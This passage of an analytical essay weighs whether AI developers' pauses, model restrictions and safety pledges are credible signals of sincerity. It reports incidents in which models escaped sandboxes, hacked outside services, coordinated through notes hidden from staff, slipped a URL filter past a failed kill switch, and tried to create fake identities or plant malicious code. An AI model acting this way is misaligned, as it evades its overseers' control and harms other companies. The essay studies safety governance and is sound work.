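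A company's leaders can change, which Patell and Guest (2026) call the type shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They write about governments, but the arithmetic is the same for companies. Suppose a costly display has raised an observer's belief that a company's leaders are sincere from 30% to 79%, as in the earlier example with few impostors. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that new leaders will take over before the next hard decision, and that they, like the average sender, have a 30% chance of being sincere. The chance that sincere leaders will make that decision is then 0.7 × 79% + 0.3 × 30%, or about 64%.

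Patell and Guest also describe what they call the power shift problem. An insincere government might accept large losses now if it expected far larger gains once it had overwhelming power. Similarly, a developer that hopes to lead a very valuable industry may regard a few million dollars as a small price for a reputation for caution.

The Flagellants' whipping could not affect the plague, but a developer that stops training to repair a faulty test environment makes an accident less likely, which benefits the public whatever the developer's motives. This usefulness also makes the pause a weaker signal of commitment to safety. Accidents are bad for the company too, so a developer that cared only about profit would often take the same precaution.

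### The delay of Claude

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions* for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. It appears to be the first study to apply costly signalling in detail to the actions of particular AI companies. It uses the same four kinds of cost as Quek. For example, public promises to test models tie a developer's hands, and money spent on testing facilities is a sunk cost. Accounting for the chips in data centers is an instalment cost, and research that makes models easier to interpret is a reducible cost.

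Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's main example of a company making a sacrifice was Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic at first decided not to release its chatbot, and released it only after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. The researchers argued that by waiting, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off (quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*). They classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost. The study presented OpenAI's signal, a system card describing GPT-4's abilities and risks, as less successful.

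The example has some weaknesses. ChatGPT's popularity suggests that Anthropic gave up a great deal by not being first, but Mowshowitz notes that even OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to take off as it did. What a sacrifice reveals depends on the loss the sender expected, and Anthropic probably expected a much smaller loss than the one that followed. Outsiders also could not see when Claude was ready, so they could not easily tell a cautious delay from an ordinary one. And the study assumed that Anthropic's motive was to promote responsible norms rather than to gain market share later, when a costly signal is supposed to establish that motive.

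Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. In an email that the New York Times obtained and Mowshowitz quotes, Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded her over the paper, which he considered dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's use of data. Toner defended it as an academic analysis, but Altman was not persuaded and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

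The Decoder relays a New Yorker report that Altman then misrepresented directors' views to one another to try to get Toner removed. He reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. The board fired him that November. Pressure from employees and Microsoft brought him back four and a half days later, and Toner lost her seat. It isn't clear how much the paper contributed to these events. Mowshowitz thinks it gave Altman a pretext, while some readers of the post doubted that it had caused any of them.

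Altman was right that such criticism carries weight. A director of OpenAI has good reason not to praise a competitor, so Toner's praise of Anthropic was more informative than the same words from an Anthropic investor. The affair also shows how quickly a company's type can change, since only one of the six directors kept his seat on the new board.

A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it will be hard to catch. We can call the leap costly, because it uses energy, or hard to fake, because a slow gazelle can't do it. Rosenstock argues that these are two ways of looking at the same thing, which complicates any attempt to count costs. For AI developers, though, the reason an act is hard to fake matters. Only a company that has built a powerful model can withhold one as too dangerous, so withholding it may advertise the company's technical ability, as the leap advertises the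 gazelle's speed, and leave the company's character in doubt.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, and four other services. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the AI agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from tests that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its own safety policy.

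OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also cut many research jobs off from the internet and greatly expanded its automatic monitoring. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

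OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that investigating the hack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That range excludes staff time and the delay itself. Investors had valued OpenAI at $730 billion earlier in the year, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Even the higher estimate is about 0.002% of that valuation, equivalent to $10 for a household worth $500,000.

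The monitoring may become the larger expense because it is ongoing. It adds about $20 million to every $100 million of computing that OpenAI monitors this way. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors. A spokesperson said customers would not pay for the monitoring. That leaves investors to pay for it, since OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

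The delay to products seems to have been short. Altman said new models would still come out soon and the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI released Astra in early September, about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI planned to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios (2026).

No government appears to have ordered the pause, but OpenAI would have had good reasons to stop and repair its systems even if it cared nothing about safety. Its safety policy had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, so carrying on would have meant openly breaking its own rules. Its models had attacked other companies, which exposed it to legal claims. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to convince investors and governments that it had its models under control.

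If developers with different public positions both pause after their models misbehave, the pause is better evidence about the incident than about the developer. Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report arguing that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, and Axios described OpenAI as having given way first. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) then reported that Anthropic had also halted training in some environments to improve its monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. A Fortune headline billed Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) as a comparison of the two companies' responses. Anthropic deserves a little extra credit because, like the friar who scourged himself in his cell, it paused before it could expect any praise.

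Toner welcomed OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her argument that the number of days matters less than whether a lab gives itself enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. This is a sensible way to judge the benefit of a pause, but it is harder for outsiders to apply than a count of days. The outside groups that OpenAI brought in were examining the hack and the models' behavior, and none appears to have confirmed how much training stopped.

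### The pause in September

On 20 September another OpenAI model escaped containment while training on a search task. It was supposed to access only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the system that filters website addresses, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that a kill switch failed.

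OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. In a November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said the pause ended on 1 October, eleven days after the escape. It has not published a cost for the pause.

This is somewhat better evidence than the August pause. It covered more of OpenAI's work, and there was less outside pressure to respond because the model had not hacked another company this time. OpenAI could perhaps have repaired the gap and carried on with its other training. But a second escape so soon after the first would have been very damaging if it had become public later. OpenAI's argument that the training was safe also depended on the model having no access to the live internet. Once that assumption failed,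 a competent company had a practical reason to stop, whatever its values.

The September escape also led to a more lasting sacrifice. In October OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Models that will later search the web for customers now have to learn from stored pages. If that makes them worse at searching, customers will share the loss, and OpenAI will be tempted to reverse the rule for as long as it lasts.

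### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic had concluded the model's hacking abilities made a general release irresponsible. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies access so they could fix weaknesses in their software before less careful developers built something similar.

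Critics called this marketing. An unnamed security expert with access to the project told the Washington Examiner (*Security expert*, 2026) that Anthropic had exaggerated, and that Mythos was simply better at coding than earlier models. The expert thought Anthropic was presenting itself as the company that had built something frightening and could be trusted to hold it back. *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, accuses the security industry of inconsistency. In April, some of the industry's leading figures published an urgent warning about Mythos and sold events on how to prepare for it. Nine weeks later, according to the post, many of the same people signed a letter telling the government that other models could do the same things.

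Anthropic replied that the restriction allowed time for repairs. It said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 of the most serious weaknesses in important software. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 problems in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an earlier Claude model.

These numbers make it hard to believe that Mythos was only hype, although more effort by Mozilla's staff could explain part of its increase. Independent testing also found evidence that the model could be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to slip malicious code into a public software project. Most came from Mythos 5, the next version, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*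 (2026).

The repairs show that restricting the model did some good, but they don't show that Anthropic was sincere, since a company mainly seeking publicity could have done the same good. Anthropic lost the money it could have made by selling Mythos widely, and it has not said how much that was. In return, it got working relationships with around 50 organisations, a great deal of publicity for its model's abilities and a reputation for restraint shortly before it sold shares to the public. An analysis by Fudan University notes that observers have linked Anthropic's safety campaigning to its share sale and valuation. Smaller companies and foreign security teams also lost out, since they may have had the same weaknesses in their software but could not use the model to look for them.

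Anthropic kept the restriction by choice for a little over nine weeks. On 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone a day later. The government allowed some large American companies and agencies to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted its order on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives this timeline.

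Around the same time, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to "a small group of trusted partners", reportedly because the government had asked it to. To the public, this would have looked much like Project Glasswing. But nobody is known to have required Anthropic's restriction in April, so it is evidence about Anthropic, while the restrictions in June are mainly evidence about the government.

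### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The government also pressed Anthropic to be less restrictive. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to permit certain military and surveillance uses. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, responded by calling Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar [with] a God-complex."

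The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a penalty it usually reserves for companies from hostile countries. No American company had ever received it, according to Chatham House. MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* reports that the government justified the label by citing a breakdown of trust and the difficulty of seeing into fast-changing AI models. Chatham House also reports that a national security directive in June ordered agencies to drop AI suppliers that restrict official use of their products. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in court.

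Patell and Guest mention Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, which roughly limits Anthropic's direct loss. A ceiling is the most a customer may spend, so Anthropic may have lost much less on the award itself. It may also have lost more elsewhere, because the label discourages other companies from using Claude in work for the Pentagon. Axios reported that officials asked two major defense contractors how much they relied on Claude before applying the label. Those contractors bore some of the burden too, since they had to consider replacing a product they used.

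This refusal is the best evidence of sincerity among the acts described here. Anthropic held to it after officials had threatened the company, so it knew roughly what it was risking. A developer that only wanted to look responsible could have accepted the Pentagon's terms and found a less risky way to improve its image. The penalty is also unusually easy to confirm, because an opponent imposed it in public and had no wish to make Anthropic look good.

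However, Anthropic had strong bargaining power. A defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to the company only because "we need them and we need them now." A developer with a weaker model would have had less hope of a compromise, so the refusal partly reflects how good Claude was. The refusal also brought Anthropic praise, which may help a company recruit staff and win customers. Transformer, for example, called the company's stand principled and admirable.

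The refusal shows a fairly narrow commitment. Anthropic did not object to military work as such, and its engineers reportedly still help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. We also can't infer from a company's position on surveillance whether it would stop developing a model that might escape human control, because a company can be sincere about one danger and less firm about another. In the same week as the refusal, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development on safety grounds.

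### Moonshot's weaker hacker

The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up capability rather than time or money. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

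The size of this sacrifice depends on the comparison. The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, which is 83% of the 57.5-point gain it would have made without the removal. A criminal who upgraded from the old model would gain a far better hacking tool. Legitimate security testers, who need many of the same skills, probably lost the most. Most customers want a model for other work and may not have noticed any difference.

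There is no sign that a government required the change. Moonshot gained some favorable coverage and perhaps some protection from blame if someone misuses the model. An insincere developer might have made the same change, since it probably lost Moonshot few sales.

In November Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anybody can run the model and check the score of 81%. The score of 90.5% is harder to check because outsiders do not have the version trained on the missing material, so they have to take Moonshot's word for how much it gave up. Outsiders can also train the published model further, and someone with enough skill and data could restore at least part of what Moonshot removed.

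### The cryptography findings

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld findings from their research on weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. They had told the US government about the weaknesses. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

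Nobody has measured how much the companies or researchers lost. The companies gave up some scientific credit, at least for now, and honest researchers may find the models less helpful. But publishing the details would have angered the agency and might have endangered the companies' own systems and customers, so even a purely selfish company would probably have kept them secret. The companies also gave the agency less than it had reportedly asked for, so the restrictions may have been partly a way to avoid stricter ones.

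Outsiders can't judge how serious the findings are without seeing them, which would defeat the purpose of keeping them secret. For now they have to rely on the companies and the government. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If Goldwasser is right, secrecy only delays the spread of these discoveries, and the value of the delay depends on whether people use it to replace the weak systems.

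### The sacrifices compared

The last column of this table is a judgement about what a developer indifferent to safety would have done in the same position.

| Sacrifice | Known cost | Who bore it | What the developer gained | Free choice? | Would an insincere developer have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays Claude | No figure; lost the chance to be first | Investors, would-be users | Later praise for caution | Yes | Possibly, if the product was not ready |
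| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training; $4–15 million to investigate the hack; 20% more computing for monitored work | Investors | Safer systems, reassurance before a share sale | Partly; its own policy and legal risk pushed it to act | Probably |
| OpenAI's September pause | Eleven days of work on its top models; no internet access in later training | Investors, perhaps customers | Safer systems | Mostly | Quite possibly, though perhaps a narrower pause |
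| Anthropic restricts Mythos | Over nine weeks of wider sales | Investors, excluded users | Publicity, about 50 partners, repaired software | Yes until 12 June, then no | Possibly |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Part of an award capped at $200 million, plus the effects of the risk label | Investors, contractors using Claude | Public admiration | Yes, against government pressure | Probably not |
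| Moonshot removes cyberattack material | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Security testers | Favorable coverage, less blame for misuse | Apparently | Quite possibly |
| OpenAI and Anthropic restrict cryptography findings | No figure; delayed scientific credit | Researchers, both companies | Goodwill, perhaps milder restrictions | Partly; the National Security Agency wanted more | Probably |

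## What becomes of safety pledges when keeping them grows expensive?

When OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026, it lost that time regardless of what it did next. A developer that only promises to pause if its models become dangerous is tying its hands instead. It gives up nothing when it makes the promise, so its credibility depends on how much breaking the promise would hurt it.

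### When a pledge holds

Let T be what the developer would gain by breaking its pledge, p the chance that outsiders notice, and R the loss that follows if they do, whether in customers, staff, lawsuits or reputation. A developer that cares only about money keeps the pledge if

p × R ≥ T.

Suppose p is 0.5 and R is $400 million, so that breaking the pledge costs $200 million on average. If the developer would gain $50 million by releasing a model before its safeguards are ready, it keeps the pledge. If a more valuable model raises that gain to $1 billion, the developer breaks the pledge and comes out $800 million ahead on average. Better detection alone would not change this, because even a certain loss of $400 million is less than $1 billion. With p still at 0.5, R would have to reach $2 billion to offset the gain.

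A developer that cares about safety has a further reason to keep its pledge. If it would give up $900 million to avoid releasing an unsafe model, it keeps the pledge until the gain from breaking it passes $1.1 billion, while an insincere developer breaks it at $200 million. Outsiders can tell the two apart only when the gain is between those figures. Below $200 million both keep the pledge, so a long record of keeping pledges that cost little is weak evidence that a developer will keep an expensive one.

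The developer can also rewrite the pledge. Everyone can see a rewrite, but it probably does less damage than an exposed breach, because the developer can explain itself and has broken no rule still in force. If rewriting would cost $120 million in lost trust, an insincere developer will do it once T passes $120 million, so it will never reach the point of cheating.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

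Anthropic (2023) made one of the clearest pledges of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

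Each level came with required safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet those requirements. It would test for danger after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and it set the tests to give warning slightly before a model reached the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

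The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe, but not for ordinary competition. In a footnote, Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement of its policies for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

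Publicizing the promise in this way gave Anthropic more to lose by breaking it. But Anthropic would judge whether a model had reached the next level, which made a breach harder for outsiders to notice. Its board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. However, Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that this second version of the policy had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. A careless competitor is much more likely than a rogue state on the brink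 of causing a catastrophe.

Smaller changes followed, according to the changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its level 3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, and it put the level 3 safeguards into force the same month. It argued that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick for bypassing the safeguards than from theft. That may well be right, but a developer that could not meet the standard in time would have had reason to make the same change.

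The largest revision came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It now promised to delay a highly capable model only if it had a clear lead over every competitor, or if there was strong evidence that all its serious competitors had their own risks under control.

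In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances. The July edition contains the phrase "we would strongly consider pausing". Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken that assurance, because the company could consider a pause and decide against it.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

In the February policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would be less able to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the revision. It said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a company could not achieve alone some of the security future models might need, such as protection against the most capable state hackers.

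The danger thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, since doing so could force it into very costly safeguards or even a pause. Making a promise depend on a developer's own measurements can lead the developer to measure less honestly.

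Anthropic said it could have avoided the problem by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals against which it would grade itself.

Williams and Freund accept that a company acting alone faces a real problem. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest revision to a promise it would not have kept. But they argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because publishing a report that admits a high risk will attract less attention than breaking a promise to stop. They also think that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if only collective action can solve the problem, and that it could have bound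 itself in less demanding ways, such as promising a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard every lab's safety commitments as worthless. If they are right to generalise, a developer that abandons a pledge also damages other developers' credibility. It therefore bears only part of the harm it does, which makes R smaller than it should be.

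The history fits the condition p × R ≥ T fairly well. Anthropic introduced the level 3 safeguards, which it says it could do at reasonable cost. It dropped its promise to pause before the higher levels could make that promise very expensive to keep. A developer interested only in profit might have done this, but so might a sincere one that had concluded that stopping while others continued would do little good.

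### OpenAI's fifth

OpenAI's best-known pledge, made in July 2023, was to give its new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, worked on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Fortune (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to that amount. The team instead drew on OpenAI's regular computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Quartz, summarising Fortune's report, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. These figures come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not published its own account of what the team received.

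The promise was also vague. One of Fortune's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On that last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years without breaking the promise. Such vagueness lowers p, because outsiders can't notice a breach if they don't know what counts as one.

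In May 2024, ten months into the four years, OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into other research after Sutskever and Leike had both resigned, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) cites. If the promise meant computing power for that team, OpenAI could no longer keep it, though the company might have argued that alignment research elsewhere in the company counted.

The condition helps explain why this pledge was so fragile. Computing power given to the team was not available for training or running products, so T was large from the start and recurred every quarter. By contrast, a promise to pause in some future emergency can require little sacrifice for years.

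### Promises to governments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, covering areas such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. They used the original wording to divide the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence in what each company had itself made public by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores each. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

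Wang and colleagues put the average score at 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later.

Compliance also varied greatly between commitments. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. The average score for protecting model weights, where better security is expensive, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority.

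The condition would predict this pattern, but the scores do not directly measure broken promises. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. A company might have good security without disclosing it. Some signatories mostly do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. High scores can also mislead, since labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made neither got full marks.

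OpenAI's first place also shows that a company's ranking depends heavily on which promises are graded. The researchers credited it with advancing AI safety research, one of the 30 indicators, for a period in which it dissolved its Superalignment team. A company can keep a general promise to advance safety research by publishing some of it. A promise to give up a fifth of its stock of computing power is much harder to keep, and OpenAI reportedly did not keep it.

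At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise, which Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* describes as a commitment to write policies on how they would assess risks and at what thresholds they would act. In March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such a framework, including Anthropic. That is the best recent figure, but it is not a compliance rate, because it covers companies whether or not they signed at Seoul.

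Writing such a policy is also easier than keeping to it. A company can publish thresholds years before any of its models reaches them, and can change the thresholds and their consequences in the meantime, as Anthropic has. Since the Seoul summit, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks. For companies under those laws, having a framework is now weaker evidence of their values than it was in 2024.

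### A model of the race

None of these pledges came with an agreed penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses evolutionary game theory to study pledges that do. In the model, pairs of teams race to build a powerful technology. A team can work safely, at some expense, or cut corners and go s times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. But a team that cuts corners has a probability r of losing everything in a disaster. Teams tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

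If both teams are safe, each gets half the prize. If both cut corners, they earn prizes s times as fast but keep them only 1 − r of the time. Ignoring smaller gains and costs, the two do better by being safe if

(1 − r) × s < 1.

But a team that cuts corners against a safe rival takes the whole prize and leaves the rival with nothing. Because of this temptation, safe work spreads by imitation only under a stricter condition:

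(1 − r) × s < 1/3.

Let r be the chance of disaster and s be how many times as fast a team becomes by cutting corners. When (1 − r) × s lies between 1/3 and 1, both teams would be better off if they both stayed safe, yet they drift towards cutting corners. If s is 1.5, this happens when r is between about 33% and 78%.

Han and colleagues then let teams commit to working safely. A commitment takes effect only if both teams agree to it, and a team that commits and then works unsafely can suffer a sanction that slows it down. Teams that refuse to commit face no sanction.

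| Chance of disaster, if cutting corners is 1.5 times as fast | Better for the two teams together | Without commitments or sanctions | With commitments and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cutting corners | They cut corners | Most refuse to commit and cut corners |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | They cut corners | Safe work becomes much more common |
| Above 78% | Safety | They are safe | They stay safe |

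Commitments therefore make teams safer only in the middle range. They work there because the successful teams are safe with partners who commit, punish partners who cheat, and cut corners against teams that refuse to commit, so those teams can no longer exploit a careful rival.

The sanction has to be effective. In one version, a team that punishes a cheat slows the cheat by 1 and itself by only 0.3, so the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe team. In another, punishing slows both teams by 1, which would stop a safe team completely if it punished a cheat. Some teams then sign the commitment, break it and prosper. An outside institution can impose the sanction instead, with similar results, though weaker penalties produce less safety.

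The model is in some ways more favourable to commitments than the real world. Teams always notice cheating, so p is effectively 1, and they can slow a cheat down directly, which a real developer cannot do to its rivals. The model also includes only the teams' own gains and losses, so when Han and colleagues find that cutting corners is better for everyone at a 30% chance of disaster, "everyone" means the developers. If a disaster would also harm the public, safety would be worth having at much lower risks, where voluntary commitments would do nothing to bring it about.

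### "We will if others do"

Anthropic's change of policy resembles a move between two strategies in this model. In 2023 it promised to be safe whatever others did, apart from the emergency exception. Teams that do this come to dominate the model only when the risk is high. In 2026 it promised to delay in some cases only if its competitors were careful too, which is closer to the strategies in which teams commit to safety when a partner does. The model partly supports Anthropic's view that careful developers should not let careless ones exploit them. But these conditional strategies worked because somebody punished cheats, and the 2026 policy has no comparable sanction.

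A conditional pledge can be easier to keep because it lowers T. The developer in the earlier example would lose $200 million on average by breaking its word. Suppose pausing alone would cost it $1 billion, including $850 million in business lost to rivals. If the rivals paused too, pausing would cost it only $150 million, so the developer would keep its pledge.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors may never take effect. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, is careful. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of qualifying, all five would qualify only about a third of the time. In a close race with even one careless competitor, neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay would apply. An insincere developer that expected such a race could make both promises with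 little risk of having to delay.

Conditional pledges can also leave everyone waiting. If two developers each promise to pause once the other has paused, neither has to go first. Han and colleagues avoid this by having a commitment take effect for both teams at the same time, and real developers could agree to do the same.

Anthropic made a third promise that is easier to trigger, because it depends on only one competitor. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match it, but only if it can do so at similar or lower cost. It did not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

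### Revision or retreat?

Developers should sometimes change their pledges. A developer that wrote its rules in 2023 could not have known how well its tests would work in 2026, and strictly following a bad rule might waste effort that would do more good elsewhere. Anthropic said from the beginning that it would revise its policy as it learned. If people treat every revision as a betrayal, developers will write vaguer promises or keep obsolete ones. But a developer that is merely backing away from its pledge can offer the same defence.

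Only some of the stated reasons were new. Anthropic had to run its tests to learn that the results could be ambiguous, but the danger from less careful rivals was not new. Anthropic had considered other companies' dangerous models in its 2023 footnote, and the evaluation group METR, which helped to develop such policies, was already warning that voluntary commitments would not be enough (METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023)). Competition may still be a good reason to avoid pausing alone, but it was as good a reason when Anthropic made the promise. Slow progress in government was partly new, because Anthropic had hoped for better.

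The timing of a revision is harder to interpret. Anthropic revised its promise before reaching the higher safety levels, which was fairer to people relying on the promise than abandoning it during a crisis would have been. Revising it early also means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise once doing so became expensive.

Anthropic's open revision of its pledge is some evidence of honesty. It could instead have kept the wording and judged that its models fell just short of the next threshold, which outsiders would have struggled to disprove. A developer that gives up a promise to pause may also still pause, as Anthropic did when it halted some of its training later in 2026.

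Finally, an outsider can check whether a developer's changes strengthen or weaken its rules. A developer that is honestly learning should sometimes find that its old rules were too weak. Anthropic's changes go both ways. In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. But most of what it has added since 2023 concerns analysis, reporting and oversight, while the February 2026 revision removed the duty that could have cost it the most.

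Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay depend on its definition of a "highly capable" model. It revised the threshold behind that definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, AI tools that only keep progress from slowing down would not count as dramatic acceleration, however much they contribute. Anthropic says it wants to detect the point at which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, which is a reasonable aim. Still, a change that made the threshold easier to reach would be better evidence of good faith, since a developer looking for a way out of its promises would have no reason to make it.

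## Do public warnings and confessions cost AI developers anything?

Outsiders can sometimes catch a developer breaking a safety pledge, but a developer that only warns the public about AI has made no pledge to break. Still, warnings are what AI companies have most in common with the Flagellants, who lay on the ground in positions that showed the crowd which sins they had committed. In both cases, people make damaging admissions in public, and the audience has to decide whether an insincere person would have made them too.

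A warning here means a claim that AI, including the AI the speaker sells, may do great harm. A confession is an admission that something specific went wrong at the speaker's own company. Their costs to the speaker can differ a lot.

### Nine hours in September

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he told the BBC that there was "a strong chance that we could all die" in the immediate future unless AI development slowed.

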